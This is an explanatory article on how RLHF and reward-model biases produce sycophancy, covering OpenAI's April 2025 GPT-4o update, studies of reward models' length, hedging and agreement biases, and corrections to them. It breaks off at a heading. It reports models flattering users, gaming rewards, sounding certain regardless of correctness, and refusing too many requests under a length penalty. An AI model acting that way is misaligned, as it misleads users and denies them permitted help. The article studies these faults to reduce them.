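
OpenAI trains its updates with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses.

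OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but was more tentative about the signal's effect. The company believed that the update's changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal and comparing the two versions, which would test the signal's effect directly.

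The explanation is plausible, because a modest change in weights can change which response scores higher. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering response 1 point below an honest one, while the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. With a weight of 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, the honest response leads by 0.4 points, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering one leads by 0.2. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI disclosed neither the weights nor how it turned thumbs ratings into a reward.

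### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model, did too. No evaluation required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns, because of the favourable results, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

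The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI evaluates such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users tend to reward agreement, a model trained partly on thumbs ratings will also do well in a test that counts them. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the judge trained on the same data as the reward models had the same weakness.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B test results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

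### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Human preference data was already known to favour agreement with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train for helpfulness. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choices from them. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about 6%. People also tended to prefer more truthful responses.

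Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation enlarges such a bias. Take a prompt in which the user states something false, and divide the possible responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let p be the share of agreeing responses under the reference model. Let M_agree be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses, and M_correct the same average over the corrections, where r is the reward and β the weight of the KL penalty. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this weight.) The exact solution of the RLHF objective then gives

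agreement after training = p · M_agree / (p · M_agree + (1 − p) · M_correct).

Agreement increases exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct. When the penalty is strong, this depends on whether agreeing responses have the higher average reward.

To see the size of the effect, suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time. Labellers consider all agreeing responses equally good, and likewise all corrections. If they prefer the agreeing response in 55% of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model scores it higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The table shows how often the trained policy agrees.

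| KL penalty β | Labellers prefer agreement 45% of the time | 55% of the time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 34% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 54% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 76% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 1% | 96% | nearly 100% |

At β = 0.1, a 55 to 45 labeller preference for agreement, which is barely noticeable in the data, raises the policy's agreement rate from less than a third to three quarters. A slight preference the other way almost eliminates agreement. In the earlier example with two reward signals, changing the weights moved the flattering response's reward from 0.4 below the other response's to 0.2 above it. With the same β and starting point, that change would raise the agreement rate from about 1% to 76%.

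The final rate of agreement also depends on how often the reference model agrees before optimisation. If it agrees only once in a thousand responses, a 55% preference for agreement at β = 0.1 raises the rate to just 0.7%.

Average rewards can mislead when optimisation is strong, because the exponential gives great weight to rare high scores. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1%, which are excellent, score 4. Agreement has the higher average, and at β = 1 the agreement rate rises from 30% to 43%. Under stronger optimisation, at β = 0.5, the few excellent corrections outweigh the rest and the rate falls to 9%. Rare, very persuasive flattery can have the opposite effect, so results under mild optimisation may not hold under stronger optimisation.

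Shapira and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to test whether selecting for reward makes answers more or less sycophantic. They first used a reward model to score responses that agreed with a user's mistake and responses that corrected it. Agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the best of more samples made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

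This fits the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues got with the reward model used to train Claude 2. Best-of-n sampling reduced two kinds of sycophancy, giving in to a user's suggested answer and repeating a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat a user's mistake and to praise work that the user claimed to like. The two experiments used different prompts and starting models, and according to the theory, the outcome depends on both.

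Better-informed labellers would help with some of this. Sharma and colleagues wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and compared responses that persuasively agreed with the user against helpful corrections. The Claude 2 reward model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to someone else, so flattery can't explain their mistakes, and they sometimes couldn't tell which answer was right.

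Thumbs ratings come from the same person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this produces more sycophantic rewards than independent labelling does, because raters who share the mistake in the prompt will favour answers that confirm it. They did not test the conjecture. If they are right, thumbs ratings are a particularly risky source of reward for questions that users are often wrong about.

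### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

The same analysis yields a correction. Shapira and colleagues looked for the policy closest, in KL divergence, to the ordinary RLHF solution among all those that agree with false claims no more often than the reference model does. There is exactly one, and training produces it if the reward for agreeing responses to such prompts is reduced by

λ = β · log(M_agree / M_correct),

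or by nothing if this number is negative. In the 55% example, λ is 0.2 at every β. The penalty cancels the lead of the agreeing responses, and the agreement rate stays at 30%. In the example with a few excellent corrections, λ is 0.57 at β = 1 and zero at β = 0.5, where agreement falls without help.

The penalty is the same for all agreeing responses to a prompt, so it doesn't change how they rank against each other. The ranking among responses that correct the user is also unchanged. The policy can still learn everything else in the reward, such as clarity or politeness. The penalty only prevents agreement from increasing, so if the reference model already agrees with 30% of false claims, the corrected policy will too.

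Applying the correction requires a detector that recognises both that the user is wrong and that the response agrees. Users often only imply their views, and a response can support a view by what it leaves out. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses, which would be reward hacking of the correction. Calculating λ for every prompt is also impractical, so Shapira and colleagues derive a version with a single λ for all prompts, which keeps agreement from rising on average. They note that Papadatos and Freedman had already reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score under best-of-n sampling. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their own minimal correction, so its advantage over cruder penalties is unproven.

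### How much sycophancy comes from earlier training

Preference training may matter less than this account suggests. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Their three benchmarks covered abandoning correct answers, echoing opinions and sparing the user's feelings. After supervised fine-tuning, when the models had learned from example responses but not yet from preferences, every score was already at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five.

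In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that different sycophantic behaviours originate at different stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained already shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. But those that could be tested in conversation mostly kept a correct answer when a user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every later version gave in more often than its pretrained ancestor. Tülu 3 gave in most often after supervised fine-tuning and less often after preference training, while OLMo 2 gave in more often after each stage.

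These findings contradict the idea that preference training is always the main source of sycophancy, but they are compatible with the formula, in which the direction of the change depends on the reward. Preference training may also have had an indirect influence, since Yang and colleagues note that much of the fine-tuning data came from stronger models that had themselves been through it. None of the three families used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, so the results are little help in estimating how much that signal contributed in April 2025. They do give reason to suspect OpenAI's other changes too, since each update involves new post-training and this one also included fresher data.

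### Whether later models are less sycophantic

OpenAI reported a large improvement with GPT-5 in August 2025. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes system card figures showing that the score on an offline sycophancy test fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. *GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the change but warns that training against obvious flattery may eventually produce flattery that users don't notice. Scores on a test for obvious flattery would still improve in that case.

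OpenAI has since extended its testing to related problems. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which compares the August model with an October update, introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance on ChatGPT. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 Instant did better on this evaluation than the August version of GPT-5 Instant but slightly worse than the October version.

Results published in 2026 are less encouraging. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes a study by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford, published in *Science* in March. The researchers gave 11 models real requests for personal advice. The models endorsed the user's conduct 49 percentage points more often than human respondents, who did so 39% of the time. In about 2,000 cases where most Reddit commenters had blamed the person asking, the models took that person's side 51% of the time. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше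 не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports another Stanford study, which tracked known weaknesses of language models over time. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown worse.

These studies measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI's figures cover successive versions of one product, while the Stanford results cover a range of models and, in the first study, only advice about personal conduct. The extreme flattery of April 2025 seems to have been fixable, but the milder tendency to take the user's side has proved more persistent.

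### Reward hacking or the wrong signal

Whether the April update counts as reward hacking depends on what the intended reward was. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. By that standard, the update was reward hacking, assuming that training did raise the combined reward. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophancy as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to appear better without improving.

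The alternative is that the model gave users what they rated highly, and OpenAI was wrong to train on those ratings. The A/B test supports this. If the policy had only exploited errors in the predicted ratings, real users would probably have been disappointed by its responses, but those in the test seemed to like them. The evidence is limited, because OpenAI has not published a comparison of predicted and actual ratings, and many users complained once the update was public. Still, it suggests that OpenAI chose and weighted the signal poorly, more than that the reward model predicted it inaccurately. Shapira and colleagues likewise regard sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences that the reward model reproduces correctly.

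The distinction affects which remedies could have worked. An ensemble of reward models, or more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the same users, would have kept the preference for agreement, and a stronger KL penalty would only have made the shift smaller. Restoring the weight of the primary signal or penalising agreement with false claims addresses the cause more directly.

OpenAI's first proposal, in April, was to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, but that may not be enough. Lee describes experiments with 2,405 people in which a single conversation with a flattering AI left participants more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that AI more and were more inclined to use it again, so a reward based on whether users come back could also favour flattery.

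## Measuring and removing length, certainty and agreement biases

Outsiders cannot test the reward signals behind the April 2025 update, but anyone can download open reward models and use them to score any response. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five such models for biases involving length, certainty, answer order, agreement with the user and writing style. They also tried to remove some of these biases without retraining the models.

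Three of the models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. They share a training pipeline, but one started from the language model Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, one from Qwen3 with 8 billion, and one from Qwen3 with 0.6 billion. Malik and colleagues, who created RewardBench 2, trained another 8-billion-parameter model, here called AllenAI Llama. The OpenAssistant project released the oldest model in 2023 and built it on a language model called DeBERTa. On RewardBench 2, Skywork Llama scored 89.4%, the best result on the leaderboard at the time, while the DeBERTa-based model scored 26.4%, barely better than guessing.

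Most of the tests use questions with known answers in arithmetic, general knowledge and reasoning. If a reward model scores a wrong answer above a right one, it has clearly made a mistake, regardless of the answers' style. But these tests leave out advice, creative writing and other open-ended tasks, where developers most need a learned reward.

### Length

For the length test, Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. They had a language model attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length (171 and 184 words on average). The same language model then rewrote the correct solution to be more verbose, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the original and verbose versions of the correct solution above the incorrect one. Without a length bias, the two columns would match.

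| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa performed at chance when the solutions were about equally long, so its 83.7% on verbose solutions reflects a preference for length. It would look competent on a benchmark where the correct answers happened to be longer.

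The four newer models have the opposite bias and penalise verbose solutions. AllenAI Llama's accuracy dropped by 25 points when the correct solution was verbose. The developers of these models had curated the training data to stop them from favouring long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. A padded solution may deserve a slightly lower score than a concise one, but it should still score higher than a wrong one.

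On RewardBench 2, the newer models' scores still rose with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Some of this may be warranted, since longer responses can be better. But a developer who looked only at the overall correlation would see a preference for length and miss the penalty on length in arithmetic.

### Certainty and answer order

To test for a bias against uncertainty, Fein and colleagues compared direct answers ("The answer is 12") with hedged ones ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12"). They argue a reward model that can do the task should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last.

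Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork Qwen 0.6B. Suppose a reward model gives a correct answer 2 points and a wrong one 1 point, but subtracts 1.5 points for hedging. A hedged correct answer then scores 0.5 and loses to a direct wrong answer, even though the model ranks the two correctly when both are direct. A policy trained on these scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

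The reward models also mostly penalised hedging on wrong answers, where a hedge would have given the user a useful warning. On arithmetic, Skywork Llama scored the hedged wrong answer above the direct one in only 0.7% of cases. But on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, AllenAI Llama scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

The penalty for hedging hardly depended on how well a reward model could do the task. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Skywork Llama scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time when it could pick out the right answer and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't.

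In a related test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which label earned the most reward. A well-calibrated reward model should give the most reward to high confidence mainly on questions it gets right. The rank correlation between the highest-reward label and the model's correctness was 0.35 for Skywork Llama, the best of the five models, and near zero for DeBERTa.

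Answer order also affected accuracy. Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer between positions A, B, C and D in multiple-choice questions. On arithmetic, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions was 28 points for DeBERTa, which favoured the last option, and between 8 and 17 points for the newer models. On MMLU, it was at most about 5 points for the newer models. When the options appeared in a sentence instead of a lettered list, Skywork Llama's accuracy with the correct answer first differed from its accuracy with the correct answer last by 24 points on arithmetic and less than 2 on MMLU.

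### Projecting out a direction

The proposed correction changes h, the list of numbers by which a reward model represents a response, just before the final layer (the reward head) turns it into a score. The correction relies on the idea that a simple trait, such as length, corresponds roughly to one direction in the space of these representations. It has four steps:

1. Collect examples with and without the trait, keeping everything else as similar as possible. For length, these are verbose and concise correct solutions to the same problems.
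2. Run the examples through the reward model and record h for each.
3. Subtract the average h of the examples without the trait from the average h of those with it, and scale the difference to length 1. The result, p, is a linear probe for the trait.
4. For every new response, remove the part of h that lies along p, and compute the reward from what remains.

The last step is a null-space projection:

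h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here p · h measures how strongly the trait is present, and α sets how much of it to remove. Except in the test with confidence labels, Fein and colleagues used α = 1, which removes all of it.

Suppose h has two numbers, the first tracking quality and the second tracking length, and the reward head computes quality + 0.5 × length. A good, short response with h = (3, 1) scores 3.5, while a worse, long response with h = (2, 4) scores 4. If verbose examples average (2, 5) and concise ones (2, 1), the difference is (0, 4), which scales to p = (0, 1). Projecting out p turns the two responses into (3, 0) and (2, 0), so the better response now scores 3 and the worse one 2.

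The outcome depends on the examples. Suppose the verbose examples were also better, and the averages differed by (3, 4). Then p = (0.6, 0.8), and after the projection the reward becomes 0.4 × quality − 0.3 × length. The correction removes more than half of the weight on quality and turns a bonus for length into a penalty. The pairs should therefore differ only in the trait, and the method works poorly when a trait and quality are hard to separate.

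With a linear reward head, the projection is equivalent to changing the head's weights, so the method adds almost no computation and doesn't change how the policy is trained. Fein and colleagues built most of their probes from about 500 questions per benchmark. To correct several biases at once, they first made the directions perpendicular so that any overlap between them was removed only once.

### What the correction achieved

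The projection closed most of the length gap for three of the four newer models. AllenAI Llama's accuracy with verbose correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy with concise ones barely changed. Skywork Llama improved by only 2 points, which was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's accuracy with verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which is the right outcome for a model that could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

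The average penalty for hedging a correct answer shrank from 22.6 points to about zero. The corrected reward models also distinguished better between questions they could and couldn't answer. On MMLU, Skywork Llama now scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one 65% of the time when it could pick out the right answer, and 34% of the time when it couldn't. The original model apparently contained information about its own reliability, but the blanket penalty on hedging hid it.

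Removing a whole direction (α = 1) can also destroy useful information. In the test with confidence labels, it cut Skywork Llama's correlation with correctness from 0.35 to 0.13, while α = 0.5 left it about the same. For Skywork Qwen 8B, however, α = 1 raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. At α = 1.5, which reverses the direction instead of removing it, the correlation fell to nearly zero in all four newer models. The best α differs between reward models, and finding it requires questions with known answers.

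The correction for answer order was the least consistent. It reduced DeBERTa's variation on multiple-choice arithmetic from 28 points to 4, but left Skywork Llama's unchanged at about 8.

To check for side effects, Fein and colleagues ran the corrected models on RewardBench 2. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with all corrections applied, and no model lost more than 2 points. In their statistical test, they checked only whether the loss was smaller than 5 points. That margin is generous, since about 5 points separate the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, but the measured losses were well below it.

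Best-of-n sampling better shows how the correction affects the answers a user would receive. For each of 807 new arithmetic problems, each reward model chose from 64 solutions by a small Llama model. The length correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length among solutions to the same problem, ignoring its sign, from 0.076 to 0.007. The share of chosen solutions that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. This gain came entirely from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. No newer model changed by more than 0.2 percentage points.

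On AlpacaEval, which consists of open-ended instructions, Fein and colleagues again had each reward model choose among 64 responses. An AI judge compared the choices with and without the correction, and the researchers adjusted the results for length. The corrected choices won 54.4% of the time for DeBERTa and between 51% and 52% for the Skywork models, but only 46.2% for AllenAI Llama. The benefit for current reward models is small, and the correction can make a model's choices worse. Fein and colleagues also had to build new probes from AlpacaEval responses instead of reusing those from arithmetic, so a developer may need new examples for each kind of task.

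Length bias should be measured within each prompt because a measurement across all prompts can miss it. A rival correction fits the overall relation between length and reward and then subtracts it. Across all AlpacaEval responses, this cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116. Best-of-n and GRPO only compare responses to the same prompt, so they would still be exposed to the bias.

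The best-of-n tests do not show what a policy would exploit next under reinforcement learning. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias can strengthen another.

### Agreement with the user

The agreement test measures a narrow form of the sycophancy seen in GPT-4o. Fein and colleagues added a suggestion, such as "I think the answer is 12", to each question. They kept only questions for which the reward model scored the right answer highest without a suggestion, so that a higher score for a user's wrong answer could not be explained by the model's inability to identify the right one.

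All five reward models often agreed with the user's suggestion even when it was wrong. Skywork Qwen 8B did so in 24% of cases, Skywork Llama in 31%, Skywork Qwen 0.6B in 43%, AllenAI Llama in 58% and DeBERTa in 63%. When the suggestion was right, agreement ranged from 60% for DeBERTa to nearly 100% for AllenAI Llama. Because AllenAI Llama also agreed with most wrong suggestions, its high agreement with right ones partly reflects a general tendency to agree.

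Fein and colleagues then built a probe from answers that agreed or disagreed with the user's suggestion, and projected it out. The table gives the results on BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The "wrong user" columns cover questions the reward model could answer alone, and show how often it favored a wrong suggestion. The "right user" columns cover questions it could not answer alone, and show how often a correct suggestion led it to the right answer.

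| Reward model | Wrong user, before | Wrong user, after | Right user, before | Right user, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 68.7% | 64.6% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 54.5% | 30.2% | 65.9% | 26.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 36.5% | 16.0% | 57.0% | 16.8% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 55.4% | 52.4% | 78.0% | 19.6% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 30.5% | 17.7% | 35.9% | 16.0% |

The correction reduced agreement with wrong users, but it usually reduced agreement with correct users more. For Skywork Qwen 8B, it prevented about 20 errors per hundred wrong suggestions and lost about 40 right answers per hundred correct suggestions. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the correction helps overall only when wrong suggestions on questions the model can answer are at least about twice as common as correct suggestions on questions it can't. On arithmetic, the correction made AllenAI Llama worse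 in both respects, raising its agreement with wrong users from 76% to 89% and lowering its agreement with correct users from 96% to 28%.

Part of this trade-off seems unavoidable. When a reward model cannot answer a question, the user's suggestion may be its only evidence about the right answer, and a correction that makes it ignore suggestions removes that evidence. A good correction would therefore have to depend on whether the reward model can answer the question without the suggestion, and so can reject a wrong one. Subtracting the same direction from every response can't make that distinction.

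### Writing style

Fein and colleagues also asked whether reward models favour text that resembles the output of particular language models. They took 4,800 responses by 24 language models to realistic user prompts, and calculated how probable each response was under ten models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each of the ten, they defined

style score = log-probability per byte under this model − median log-probability per byte under the other nine.

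If a response has a log-probability of −0.5 per byte under one model and a median of −0.6 under the others, its style score for that model is 0.1. Subtracting the median removes the effect of text that is likely under every model, such as common phrases. Measuring per byte makes the log-probabilities comparable across models, which divide text into tokens differently.

The absolute rank correlation between style score and reward averaged about 0.1 for each reward model, but some correlations were much larger. Similarity to Qwen2.5 7B correlated with reward at 0.37 for Skywork Qwen 0.6B and at 0.25 for Skywork Llama, while similarity to Llama 2 7B correlated at −0.21 for Skywork Llama. Squaring a correlation gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation in reward ranks is associated with style, which is about 1% for the average correlation and about 14% for the largest.

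Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to reward familiar styles because their training data contain many responses by these model families. They add that this preference might help explain why reward models work better with policies built on the same base model. The correlations support this idea only weakly. Skywork Qwen 8B's reward correlated at just 0.06 with similarity to its own base model, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Skywork Qwen 0.6B, the correlation with its own base was slightly negative.

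Quality could explain some of the pattern, because text that resembles a stronger model's output may also tend to be better. All five reward models gave higher scores to responses that resembled Qwen2.5 7B's, but none did so for Qwen2.5 0.5B, a much smaller model from the same series. Separating style from quality would require responses with the same content in different styles, like the matched solutions in the length test.

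### Which biases yield to a linear correction

Fein and colleagues divide the biases into two classes. Length, hedging and answer order are "low-complexity", meaning that removing a few directions reduces them substantially. Agreement and style are "high-complexity", because they are entangled with information the reward model needs.

To find separate evidence for this division, they trained a linear classifier to recognise each trait from the reward model's internal representations. They then removed the direction that the classifier used and trained a second classifier. They scored both by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random example with the trait above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

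For length, the first classifier scored 0.84 to 1.00 before removal and the second scored 0.51 to 0.77 after it, so one direction held most of the information. Skywork Qwen 0.6B had the highest score after removal and seems to encode length along several directions. For agreement, the classifier scored only 0.49 to 0.77 at distinguishing agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one, which helps explain why the projection removed both kinds of agreement.

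The boundary is less clear for style. The first classifier scored 0.66 to 0.85 and the second 0.53 to 0.62, so removing one direction left little that a linear classifier could detect. For answer order, the first classifier scored about 0.65 on two of the reward models, no better than for style, yet Fein and colleagues put it in the low-complexity class. A correction can also work on one reward model and not on another, so developers should test it on their own model.

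Shapira and colleagues' penalty for agreeing with false claims would avoid the trade-off, but it requires detecting such agreement, and the low AUC suggests that a linear probe on the reward model's final representation would not be accurate enough.

### Correcting the bias during training

Earlier methods build the correction into the training of the reward model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two heads, one for quality and one for length. The sum of their scores has to predict people's choices through the usual Bradley–Terry loss. An added term,

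|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length,

pushes the quality score to be unrelated to length and the length score to follow it closely. Another term keeps the weights of the two heads perpendicular. Before reinforcement learning, the developer discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality score alone.

In Chen and colleagues' complete results, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.451 to −0.03, while accuracy on test comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. People had chosen the longer response in 66% of these comparisons, and accuracy on those fell from 86.8% to 82.4%. Where people had chosen the shorter response, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%. That is still worse than chance, so the quality score may have kept a preference for features that tend to accompany length, such as detail, even though its overall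 correlation with length was close to zero.

Chen and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and a simpler reinforcement learning method, and GPT-4 graded the results. They compared policies whose responses were about equally long, because GPT-4 tends to favour long responses. Except at very short lengths, the policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary runs included a length penalty. Eight students who compared a sample of responses also preferred ODIN's. This is stronger evidence than best-of-n provides that ODIN improves the policy, though it comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model. ODIN also needs a trait that a program can measure for every training response, which is easy for length but harder for agreement.

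Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, took a more general approach based on causal reasoning. Ideally, the reward for a response would stay the same if only an irrelevant factor, such as its length, had been different. Training for this directly would take pairs of responses that differ in nothing else, which are hard to produce. Wang and colleagues instead sort responses into bins by the irrelevant factor and penalise differences between the bins:

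loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ · sum over pairs of bins of MMD(rewards in one bin, rewards in the other).

MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An unconditional version compares all responses in each bin, while a conditional version compares chosen responses with chosen ones and rejected with rejected. The conditional version therefore still allows rewards to differ between bins if one bin contains more chosen responses.

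Equal distributions are necessary for the ideal but don't guarantee it, since errors on individual responses can cancel out within a bin. The penalty can also remove warranted differences. In one experiment, a model classified film reviews as positive or negative after training on data in which every positive review was linked to one topic. For reviews that mentioned music, the conditional version cut a measure of bias from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy fell from 74% to 56%. The unconditional version cut the bias only to 9.5 but raised accuracy to 88%.

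The same penalty can target group bias. Wang and colleagues sorted about 35,000 training dialogues into 60 bins by the demographic groups they mentioned. They then measured how much a person's race, gender or age affected the trained policy's decisions in hypothetical cases, such as who should have priority for a kidney transplant. The average effect fell from 0.121 with an ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional version of the penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. But under the conditional version, the effect of gender rose from 0.181 to 0.264 in cases of implicit discrimination.

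Wang and colleagues also reported a large reduction in sycophancy. They put the phrase "Yes, you are right." in the chosen response in 80% of training pairs and in the rejected response in the rest. After PPO with an ordinary reward model, 93% of test prompts produced the phrase in all 50 sampled responses. The unconditional version of their method lowered this to 63% and the conditional version to 20%. But the user always suggested the correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method could reduce only mistaken agreement.

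## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model with a penalty on long responses. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. The researchers call this bias substitution, where a correction weakens one bias in the reward and the policy shifts toward another without improving.

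### The experiment

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The reward model was Skywork Llama, the highest-scoring of the five that Fein and colleagues tested. Lamparth and colleagues trained the policy with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, and subtracted a penalty from each score:

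reward = Skywork score − λ · (number of tokens / 100).

They compared λ = 0, 4 and 8. With λ = 8, a response that is 25 tokens shorter gains 2 points. Each setting had four runs with different random seeds, and each run took 600 training steps with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.02).

They then gave every trained model 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz that the model answers in its own words, and asked it to state the probability that its answer was right. They also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The table shows averages over the four runs. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The AUC is the chance that the model's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one.

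| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. At λ = 8, the changes in length, confidence, TriviaQA accuracy, calibration error and AUC were all statistically significant. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked without side effects.

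The model's overconfidence, measured as average confidence minus accuracy, rose from 24 percentage points at λ = 0 to 43 points at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 points of this increase and higher confidence for 4. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

The strength of the penalty also matters. At λ = 4, responses were about as long as before training, so the penalty roughly cancelled the growth in length. Its side effects were at or near the threshold of significance. The harm was clear at λ = 8, where responses became much shorter than the original model's. Lamparth and colleagues think they might have confirmed an effect at λ = 4 too with more than four runs.

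They did not test directly whether the policy earned more reward by sounding confident, but inferred it from evidence that reward models score confident answers higher, such as the penalty on hedged answers that Fein and colleagues measured. The length penalty may also have harmed the model's recall of facts in some other way, with the extra confidence as a side effect. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and training capped responses at 256 tokens.

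Some evidence from other models supports this. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Miao and colleagues, who applied the same kind of length penalty to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using PPO and a different reward model. Response quality still declined late in training, and this time the policies refused too many requests. Miao and colleagues gave examples of the refusals but did not compare how often penalised and unpenalised policies refused.

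### Why the pressure moves

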